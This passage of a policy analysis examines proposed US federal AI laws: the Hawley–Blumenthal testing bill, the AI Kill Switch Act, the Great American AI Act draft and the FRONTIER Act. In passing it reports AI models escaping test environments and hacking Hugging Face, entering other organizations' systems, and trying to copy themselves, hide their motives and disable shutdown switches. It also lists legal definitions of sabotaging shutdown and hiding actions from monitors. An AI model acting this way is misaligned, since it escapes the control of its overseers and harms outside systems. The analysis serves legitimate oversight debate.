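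If the department set up the program on the last permitted day and tested continuously, it would have about nine months of results for its first plan. It would also have to develop options, including "potential nationalization," for responding if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. None of these recommendations would bind a developer until Congress passed another law.

Hawley and Blumenthal therefore agree with those who want disclosure first that Congress needs evidence before it writes detailed rules, but they differ on where to get it. A company that writes its own safety report chooses the tests and the wording, while the department could run tests that the company did not choose and might not want.

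Hawley and Blumenthal originally proposed stricter regulation. Under their September 2023 framework, an independent body would have licensed companies building sophisticated general-purpose models, on condition that the companies tested them before release, managed their risks and reported adverse incidents. In April 2024, Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and three colleagues proposed licensing for the largest models, focusing more narrowly on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. They listed the Department of Energy among the agencies that might run the system. Romney's bill that December would have put a new Commerce Department office in charge, but it died when that Congress ended a few weeks later. The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill includes licensing only as something for the Energy Department to recommend.

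### Why these two senators agree

Hawley is a conservative and Blumenthal a liberal, but both are former state attorneys general, and they led the Senate's hearings on AI together in 2023. At a hearing on September 30, 2026, described in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley spoke about AI agents much as a product-liability lawyer would, calling them "a product" and saying that whoever makes one recklessly should answer for the damage. The senators' 2023 framework also called for making AI companies liable for harm.

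The bill's broad list of harms also helps it appeal to both parties. When Hawley introduced it, FedScoop quoted him as saying that national security, civil liberties and labor protections must not "take a back seat to AI." A Republican worried about China and jobs can support the same tests as a Democrat worried about surveillance and market power. They would find it harder to agree on what to do about the results, and the bill postpones that decision. It also contains no preemption clause, so neither senator has to give up state laws in exchange for federal testing.

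### Objections to federal testing

When the bill appeared, the White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation and weaken the United States against China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst made similar arguments at Hawley's 2026 hearing. There is some basis for worrying about delay, since the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test. If release had to wait for results, an understaffed department could hold up every American frontier model without intending to. The sponsors, however, wrote in a September 2026 letter to congressional leaders that Congress could not put off legislation much longer and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." A fixed testing period could address both concerns if developers could release their models when it ended, whether or not the department had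 finished.

Giving the department a model's weights would create a security risk, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, and each new copy gives thieves another target. The bill makes the testing classified, and the department has long experience of guarding nuclear secrets. But no clause limits how long it may keep a company's weights or what else it may do with them. Existing law gives trade secrets some protection against public-records requests, but that protection wouldn't prevent espionage. The department could avoid most of the danger by testing models on the developers' own computers. The bill allows this because it permits the department to request weights but doesn't require it to.

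The department would also need skilled people quickly, and the bill provides no money. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed this out and called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become active regulation. That prediction is close to the sponsors' stated purpose, since the department would have to recommend licensing within a year. The shortage of money is the more serious criticism. CAISI has little money even for voluntary testing, and the Energy Department would have 90 days to prepare for compulsory testing of every frontier model. The department knows things about nuclear weapons that no company's testers are allowed to know, but it has no such obvious advantage in judging whether a model threatens the labor market.

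The president can fire the Secretary of Energy at will, which opens the program to political misuse. An administration that wanted to punish a company could keep requesting more material and treat any refusal as a violation that barred release and brought daily fines. It could not fail the company's model, because the program has no pass-fail standard. The bill requires that requests be "necessary to carry out the program," but it creates no appeal, so a company would have to rely on general administrative law. Since the results would be classified, outsiders could not easily tell whether the department had treated two rivals alike. The White House's decision to stop CAISI from publishing its assessments suggests that this is a practical concern.

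Even well-run testing before release can come too late. The Claude models that entered other organizations' systems in 2026 did so during tests. Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Hawley's hearing that Congress should require evaluations during development and internal use. The bill partly meets this request, because a developer's duties begin when it prepares to train a model. But the bill can halt only release, which it defines as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company that refused to cooperate could pay the fine and keep using the model internally.

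### The push for a vote in September 2026

The bill got new attention in September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products might threaten human survival. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. They argued in their letter that swarms of AI agents hacking public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. But President Trump had just called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would take no action on AI before a recess that ran past Election Day.

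The bill does not appear to have received a floor vote. As of June, its last recorded action was its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced (LegisLetter, *S. 2938*). On September 30, Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support it. By then, separate talks among Senate leaders had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). At about the same time, a Republican objection blocked another AI safety bill, from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

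Hawley had meanwhile announced a second bill, which would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The two bills could reinforce each other. If federal testers called a model's safeguards weak and the developer released it anyway, the developer would have trouble claiming it had acted carefully, provided a court could see the classified report.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

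Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed to act on models more directly in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which they introduced in the House on July 23. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

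The bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security to issue a rule within 90 days requiring large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down altogether. The bill has no testing program, but this requirement is a safety standard in the strict sense, because a company without these abilities would be breaking the law regardless of its own safety framework. California's S.B. 1047 contained a similar requirement.

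The duty would apply to companies that offer a model as a hosted service and earn at least $500 million a year from such technology. The model must have used more than $100 million worth of computing power in development. The department could change these definitions every year by regulation, a much easier process than the act of Congress needed under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Companies would have 15 days to report a *covered incident*, which means one of the following:

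- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires any harm, and its thresholds are far below those in the FRONTIER Act, which has emergency orders of its own.

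Once the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determined that an incident had occurred, the department could order the company to take proportionate measures, such as suspending one account or shutting down the whole model. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had complied, and the department would verify its compliance. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

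These provisions protect companies better than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does, because they set a trigger, a right of appeal and a maximum fine, and exempt confidential submissions from public-records requests. They also leave gaps that the sponsors' account does not mention. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) claims that the bill addresses the problems caused by two recent events, but the bill's text does not clearly cover either event.

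One was the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. The definition of a covered incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing." The government could argue that this exclusion stopped applying once the model escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still "structured testing," which the bill doesn't define.

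The other was the Commerce Department's use of an export law against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Under the bill, a model's skill at hacking would not by itself justify an order. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm," but the government could issue orders only after an incident.

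A switch also might not work. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* noted that models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable the switch. A company can turn off its own servers, but not a copy running on someone else's. Foreign customers may instead fear that the switch will work and Washington will control it. Politico cited a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in U.S. technology, the day before Lieu and Moran introduced a bill with that name.

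The bill had not become law by late November 2026. House Democrats have since made Ted Lieu their caucus chair, and he wants the bill passed in the post-election session, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That session must end by January 3, 2027.

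## The Great American AI Act draft: federal duties in exchange for limits on state law

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would leave state AI laws alone. Through most of 2025, the White House and many Republicans in Congress instead wanted a federal law that blocked state AI rules and put little in their place, but they could not get it through the Senate. In June 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported that idea, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a trade. Frontier developers would face federal disclosure requirements and outside audits, and in exchange, states would lose the power for three years to regulate how companies develop AI models.

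### Attempts to block state laws without a federal replacement

The moratorium that Republicans put into the 2025 budget bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that restrict or regulate AI. It covered automated decision systems as well as AI models, with an exception for laws that promoted AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed it, according to Inside Privacy.

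Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then backed out. The Daily Caller News Foundation quoted her as saying that until Congress passed its own protections for children and privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens." She objected to preemption with nothing in return, which left room for a deal that included federal protections. Blackburn and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium in July 2025. The 99–1 vote overstates opposition to the moratorium, since Cruz himself voted for the amendment after the compromise collapsed. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell said that the result would let the parties work together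 on a federal framework.

President Trump revived the idea in November, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the defense authorization bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress passes it nearly every year. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected.

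Trump turned to an executive order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he signed on December 11. A president cannot repeal state laws by order. This one instead threatened some states' access to federal money, including broadband grants, according to *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents. It also called for a federal statute that would override conflicting state rules while protecting children and copyright, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework*.

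A Justice Department task force on state AI laws got its first result in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, to block the state's AI act. The department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days later, the court blocked enforcement entirely. Colorado has since replaced the act with a narrower law. Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, counts the case as a win for the administration but concludes that preempting state AI laws will take a bipartisan compromise. Only Congress can displace a whole category of state laws at once, since a lawsuit can challenge just one law at a time and needs its own legal ground.

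### Voluntary testing after Mythos

According to Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, the administration's main approach to AI safety until the spring of 2026 was to try to stop states from legislating on it. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April changed that. Mythos finds software vulnerabilities, which threatens the government's own networks, so officials who had dismissed talk of AI disasters could see it as an ordinary security problem.

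In early May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and CAISI renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first.

The change had limits. Trump postponed the May 21 signing of an executive order on testing, saying he disliked "certain aspects." He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives, as Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The version he signed on June 2 cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

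Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners," early users who can use it to strengthen their own defenses. The order sets no computation threshold, and its testing program does not cover biological weapons or loss of control. It also rules out any reading that authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

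Ten days later the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. Bullock writes that, in practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. Anthropic was allowed to offer it again after working with the government on its security. The government had not asked Congress for this power, and the company had no established procedure for contesting the decision. Other developers could also conclude that declining voluntary tests was risky. OpenAI worked closely with the government before it launched GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model.

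Reuters reported in early August that the testing framework was complete, according to PYMNTS's *White House Finalizes Voluntary AI Cybersecurity Testing Framework* (2026). Companies including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft went to Washington on August 4 to review it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The test questions could help an attacker, so there is a reasonable case for hiding them, but that case doesn't extend to hiding what the companies have agreed to do.

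Voluntary testing also did nothing about state laws. For that, Republicans needed a statute and therefore Democratic votes in the Senate.

### What developers would have to do

Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support preemption publicly. Bullock reports that Trahan cited Mythos as her reason for agreeing. On June 4 the two released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with support from Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters. The draft is open for comments and is not yet a bill that Congress can vote on. Much of its 269 pages covers other subjects, such as AI education, research and data on lost jobs.

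The draft uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward it. A company needs more than $50 million in annual revenue to count as a frontier developer, a minimum that the state laws do not have. The heavier duties start at $500 million. The definition of catastrophic risk omits the state laws' requirement that the deaths or damage come from a single incident. Thousands of small frauds run by a model with no meaningful human oversight could apparently qualify if together they took more than $1 billion.

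Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework would have to cover how they manage models they use only internally. Every frontier developer would also have to publish a report with each new model, as California requires.

Incident reporting would be broader than in California because an incident would not have to hurt anyone. A developer would have to tell CAISI about unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control, or "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures." The last category is so broad that a student who talked a chatbot past one of its filters would arguably trigger a report, and CAISI might get thousands of these. Unlike California's law, however, the definition does not mention a model that deceives its developer. The reporting deadlines would match California's.

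Twice a year, large developers would have to hire an IVO licensed by CAISI to check whether they were complying and whether their safeguards were adequate. The IVO could see unredacted records and would report confidentially to CAISI. The listed penalties would apply to a company that fails to hire an IVO, withholds access, or misrepresents or does not respond to the findings, but not to one that does not follow the IVO's recommendations.

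The draft would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation and count each day of a continuing violation separately. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that this might be weaker than state law, since New York and Illinois allow $3 million for repeat violations and no state clearly limits a continuing violation to one fine a day. The comparison depends largely on how courts would count violations. If a California court treated a missing safety framework as one violation, the maximum fine would be $1 million however long the company waited, while the draft would allow up to $100 million for a delay of a hundred days.

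The sponsors described these duties as "transparency," auditing and whistleblower protection, but one clause would also let the Commerce Department issue regulations on "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Like the FRONTIER Act's rulemaking power, that clause would arguably let the department set safety standards. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) mentions only minimum quality standards and updates to definitions. It overstates the power to update definitions, since the draft has CAISI recommend changes to the main ones to Congress.

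State attorneys general could choose to receive the confidential reports and could bring their own lawsuits against developers. Trahan's office argues that with several enforcers, the federal government would not be "a single point of failure." But the text gives the federal attorney general priority. A federal lawsuit would prevent a state from suing the same company over the same violation and pause any state case already under way. A federal administration friendly to a developer could therefore file a case, settle it cheaply and leave the state with no case to pursue.

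Another clause might accidentally weaken enforcement. If a company gives CAISI information under the list of the center's duties, no government may use that information "to regulate an activity of such entity." Those duties include receiving audit results. The drafters probably had voluntary sharing in mind, but a company's lawyers could argue that the clause also covers audit findings.

The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI through 2029. Congress would still have to appropriate the money in separate legislation.

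### What states would lose

The draft would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Development means what a company does to a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, such as civil rights and consumer privacy laws, as well as laws on how businesses offer or use AI. People could still sue under product liability law.

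The bar on state laws covers far more companies than the federal duties do. It applies to "any" AI model, including a small company's hiring software, while the federal safety rules cover only catastrophic risk from the largest models. California's A.B. 2013, for example, requires developers of every size to publish summaries of their training data. The draft would end that duty without imposing a federal one on small developers.

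Trahan's office distinguishes between state laws the draft would "federalize" and those it would preempt, though states would lose their own version either way. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* points out that the draft itself does not make this distinction.

| State law | What it regulates | Expected effect | According to |
|---|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois S.B. 315 | Frontier model safety | Displaced; similar federal duties | Trahan's office |
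| California A.B. 2013 | Summaries of training data | Displaced | Trahan's office |
| California S.B. 942 | Watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video | Partly displaced; voluntary federal standards | Trahan's office |
| Texas's AI law, known as TRAIGA | Among other things, building AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material | Almost certainly displaced | Bullock |
| Colorado S.B. 189 | Narrower replacement for the state's AI act | Almost certainly displaced | Bullock |
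| Some California privacy rules | Automated decisions | Almost certainly displaced | Bullock |
| Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act and similar laws | Children's safety when using chatbots | Uncertain | Bullock |

Bullock doubts that a court would read the draft as preempting only the three frontier safety laws, as some commentators do. No existing federal law uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so judges would look at similar laws. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not stand or walk, because federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses and the sales ban did so in effect. By the same reasoning, a court might treat a state ban on chatbots that flirt with children as a rule about development if a company could comply only by retraining its model. The draft's explicit protection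 for laws on deployment weighs against that reading, and Bullock accepts that the outcome is uncertain.

The timing also favors the companies. The bar on state laws would begin on enactment, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire their first IVOs. If the President signed the draft on January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act would lapse on the day it was due to take effect, and California could no longer penalize a company for breaking its own safety framework. No federal duty to follow one would exist until 2028. The safety duties and the bar would both expire at the start of 2030, after two years of binding frameworks and about four rounds of audits. Trahan's office presents the three-year limit as a way to keep Congress engaged. It might work, because industry would lose preemption and safety advocates would lose the audits if Congress let both lapse.

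### Who rejected the draft

The draft met opposition from both parties. On the day of its release, the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said it did "not meet the enormity of the moment" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026)). Lieu later complained that the draft left out too many issues, and he promised a Democratic framework by the end of the year, according to The Center Square's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*.

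Unions and consumer groups were angrier. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen called it "disastrous" and argued that Congress had failed for years to protect children online or pass a consumer privacy law, so states should not give up their powers on the promise that it would do better with AI. He also warned that the safety duties would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them.

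Preemption divided Republicans as well. Representative Chip Roy of Texas, a staunch conservative, called it a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Opponents on the left and right defended different state laws, but both wanted states to keep the power to pass them. State officials, who had already fought off the moratorium, saw the draft as another attempt to take that power away, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

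AI safety groups had the most to gain from the draft, and most of their criticism was about its limits on state law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the focus on catastrophic risk and supported the outside audits, but he opposed the draft, telling Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that it turned a floor into a federal ceiling. His group had begun running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state before the draft came out. Industry was friendlier but not satisfied. NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the effort but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime," which it feared would expose trade secrets.

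The sponsors also had no assurance of support from their own leaders. House Speaker Mike Johnson said he had not reviewed the draft and that the House would act once there was consensus on a package. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

### Was the trade worth making?

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought Congress should reject it as written. He praised it mainly because it would let federal agencies write regulations. California's law allows a company to publish a framework that covers every required topic but says almost nothing, and he cites xAI's cursory document as an example. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for such documents. Illinois requires audits, but companies choose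 and pay their auditors, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Auditors will therefore compete to be undemanding. Companies would also pay their auditors under the federal draft, but CAISI could impose conflict-of-interest rules and revoke an auditor's license.

Bullock also wants the government to start building expertise now. He argues that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security within a few years, the federal government will have to regulate it, and that no agency can learn how in a few weeks. The Fable episode supports his argument, since officials faced with an alarming model turned to an export law written for other purposes.

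He also criticized the federal duties. The whistleblower clause would protect only employees who report violations of federal law, though a lawful experiment could also be dangerous. The draft has no clear way to make companies fix the problems auditors find. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the system, had shown little interest in AI safety. Trahan's office signaled that it might fix the whistleblower and audit provisions, and Bullock thought even flawed versions were better than nothing.

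His verdict was negative because of preemption. He worried less about existing state laws than about those that states would otherwise pass from 2027 through 2029, when models will be more capable and the risks harder to deny. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. If Congress adopted a framework suited to 2026 and then failed to update it, preemption would block the legislatures most likely to respond. The three-year limit reduces this danger, but three years is a long time in AI, and Congress could renew preemption without strengthening the federal duties.

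The sponsors' case for the trade begins with the fact that developers build a model in one state and people use it in all fifty. Protections "that depend on your zip code are not enough," Obernolte and Trahan wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is a good argument for a federal minimum, but it does not explain why states should be unable to add to it. Houchin gave the Republican reason for limiting state law in the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), warning that a patchwork of fifty state laws would hold American companies back against China.

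The political argument is that Republicans have little reason to vote for new duties on AI companies without preemption, and no federal law can pass without Republican votes. On this view, the draft should be compared with having no federal law, since a version without preemption could not pass. Obernolte accepted audits and daily fines to get preemption, which gives this argument some support, and it is hard to see what else Democrats could have offered him. But the argument is too strong if it means that no Republican will support AI rules without preemption. Hawley's testing bill has no preemption clause, and Roy's objection suggests that preemption loses some Republican votes as well as winning others.

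The argument also shows only that some preemption may be necessary, not how much. Bullock would accept a federal law that replaced state rules on frontier safety reports, incident reporting and audits with stronger federal ones. He thought that most AI safety advocates would then support the bill or stay neutral, and that child-safety groups might too. Such a law would leave in force Texas's rules on AI and child abuse material and California's rules on training data. It would give industry less, because companies would still face many different state laws on other subjects. The draft did not test whether Republicans would accept this narrower preemption. Obernolte told Politico that he would press on and divide the draft into several bills, since it fell under the jurisdiction of several House committees.

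## The FRONTIER Act: published frameworks, licensed verifiers and emergency orders

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks reworking their draft. On July 23, 2026, they and the four members who had backed the draft introduced its frontier-safety provisions in the House as H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. The FRONTIER Act is 74 pages long, compared with the draft's 269, and leaves out the provisions on education, research and jobs. It adds a provision letting the Commerce Department suspend a model.

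Supporters of the FRONTIER Act disagree about what kind of law it would be. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Trahan promised "commonsense transparency and independent oversight," while Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, spoke of "safety standards." Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised it as "audit-and-disclosure infrastructure," according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*. The consumer group Public Knowledge, quoted in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*, wanted "binding legal regimes" for frontier models and called the bill the best proposal so far. The text partly supports each description, because a developer's duties depend on its size.

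### Three tiers of developer

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. The monetary thresholds cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to | Report on each new model; report incidents |
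| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Ongoing assessment by an IVO, with a report at least every six months |

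The lowest tier has no revenue minimum, so a start-up with no revenue would have to report incidents as soon as it began training a frontier model. Before or at release, it would also have to publish a report on the model's uses, restrictions and catastrophic-risk assessments. But the report need only include assessments made under the developer's safety framework, and the bill requires frameworks only from large developers, so a smaller company without one would not have to list any assessments.

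A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A research company that spent $12 billion in three years and earned $40 million would therefore stay in the lowest tier, with no required framework or audit, even if its models were as powerful as any other company's. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, calls this a loophole and wants either test to be enough for the very large tier.

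A large developer's framework would cover much the same subjects as one under California's law. It would have to explain how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Every year an outside auditor would check whether the company had "substantially complied" with the framework. Neither the auditor nor the company could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted records, though the company could require it to read them on the premises and could restrict its notes. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit.

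Large developers would also have to register with the Commerce Department and name their main owners. The bill forbids an unregistered large developer to build or run a frontier model. This is weaker than a licensing requirement because no official could reject a properly completed registration, and the fine for not registering is $10,000 a day, a small amount for a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI.

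### Reporting incidents

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would administer most of the system. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary once they had good reason to believe one had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement.

The bill's list of incidents is close to California's. It covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases of a model deceiving its developer.

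Under California law, stolen weights or a loss of control must be reported only if someone is killed or hurt. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, so the Commerce Department could learn of near misses. However, the Act does not define loss of control, so a company could argue that a model that briefly escaped a test environment had remained under control in every important way.

The reports would be confidential, though state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. Unless the Under Secretary required more by regulation, the reports would need to include little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether the developer was using the model internally. The Under Secretary would have to review every developer's reports but could not subpoena documents. If the developer was very large, the Under Secretary could order an IVO to investigate, but for smaller developers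 would have to rely on what the company chose to disclose.

Each violation of these disclosure duties could bring a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general who had opted in could sue. As in the June draft, a federal lawsuit would pause a state's case over the same violation, but the state could resume its case if the federal one ended without a ruling or settlement that resolved the matter.

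### Where the bill goes beyond disclosure

The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to publish its framework and follow it, as California law does. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction as well as a fine. A court could then stop a release that violated a specific commitment in the framework, but it would have little to enforce if the commitment were vague.

The Under Secretary could limit this kind of vagueness. Within 180 days of enactment, and after public comment, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, then review them every year. These could require a company to state a risk threshold or, on a broader reading, could cap the threshold. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says in its summary that frameworks must conform to the minimums, but the bill's text is less clear. Section 4 lists what a framework must contain without mentioning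 the regulations in section 3, and its fines apply to violations of "this section." A company whose framework fell short of a regulation could therefore argue that the bill set no penalty for that. A court would probably reject this argument, since accepting it would make the minimum requirements nearly pointless, but adding one sentence to the bill would remove the doubt.

For very large developers, the bill also requires the IVO to judge whether the company's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." This goes well beyond disclosure, because an outsider would judge the company's decisions against a test the company did not write. However, no clause directly requires a developer to reach an acceptable level. The bill is a disclosure law for the smallest frontier developers. For large ones it adds enforceable promises with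 a federal minimum, and for very large ones it adds a safety standard that their verifiers must apply.

### How an IVO would work

To become an IVO, an organization would send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests, methods, staff and subcontractors, and how it would keep up with new kinds of model. The Under Secretary could grant a license only after finding the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Panels of experts on particular dangers, such as biological weapons, could advise on the decision.

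The IVO could demand any records, staff time and system access it reasonably needed from the company that hired it. Its assessment would include models the company used only internally. It would send each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. A very large developer could redact the public version, but the government could always see the original. By contrast, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report under an agreement that let Anthropic veto or redact what METR wrote.

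The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified failed to meet the benchmark. An IVO could keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the models failed because the developer didn't make that fix. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, perhaps too strong, since a cautious verifier might report every conceivable weakness to protect itself. The exception also suggests that the drafters expected some developers to ignore their verifiers.

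The bill lets an injured person sue an IVO over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and it requires clear and convincing evidence. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that the June draft also had a liability shield. Some protection is probably necessary, because few organizations would verify a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But with this protection, a careless IVO mainly risks losing its license, so deterrence depends heavily on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke it.

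### What happens if a developer ignores its IVO

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose biological-weapons filter failed in two days, is very large. On March 1, its IVO reports that the filter is inadequate and recommends withholding the new model until the filter withstands two weeks of expert attack. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. On March 15, it replies that it will release the model on March 20 and improve the filter over the summer.

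The IVO, which has until March 22 to give a signed opinion, finds the plan inadequate. On March 31, the last day allowed, the company sends that opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted copy of the original report. The company has met every deadline, and the model has by then been on the market for eleven days.

The fines for very large developers cover failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access, failing to respond and misrepresenting the company's actions. They don't cover failing to carry out the recommended corrective actions, so a developer can openly refuse to do so without breaking this part of the bill. It would be in more legal danger if it told the Under Secretary that it would delay a release while secretly planning not to.

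Refusing would still have consequences. The Under Secretary would have known of the problem since March 1 and could order a further assessment. Customers and journalists could read whatever the company had not redacted. If someone later used the model to make a weapon, the victims' lawyers would want the IVO's report as evidence that the company had known its filter was weak. If the IVO thought the danger was imminent, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

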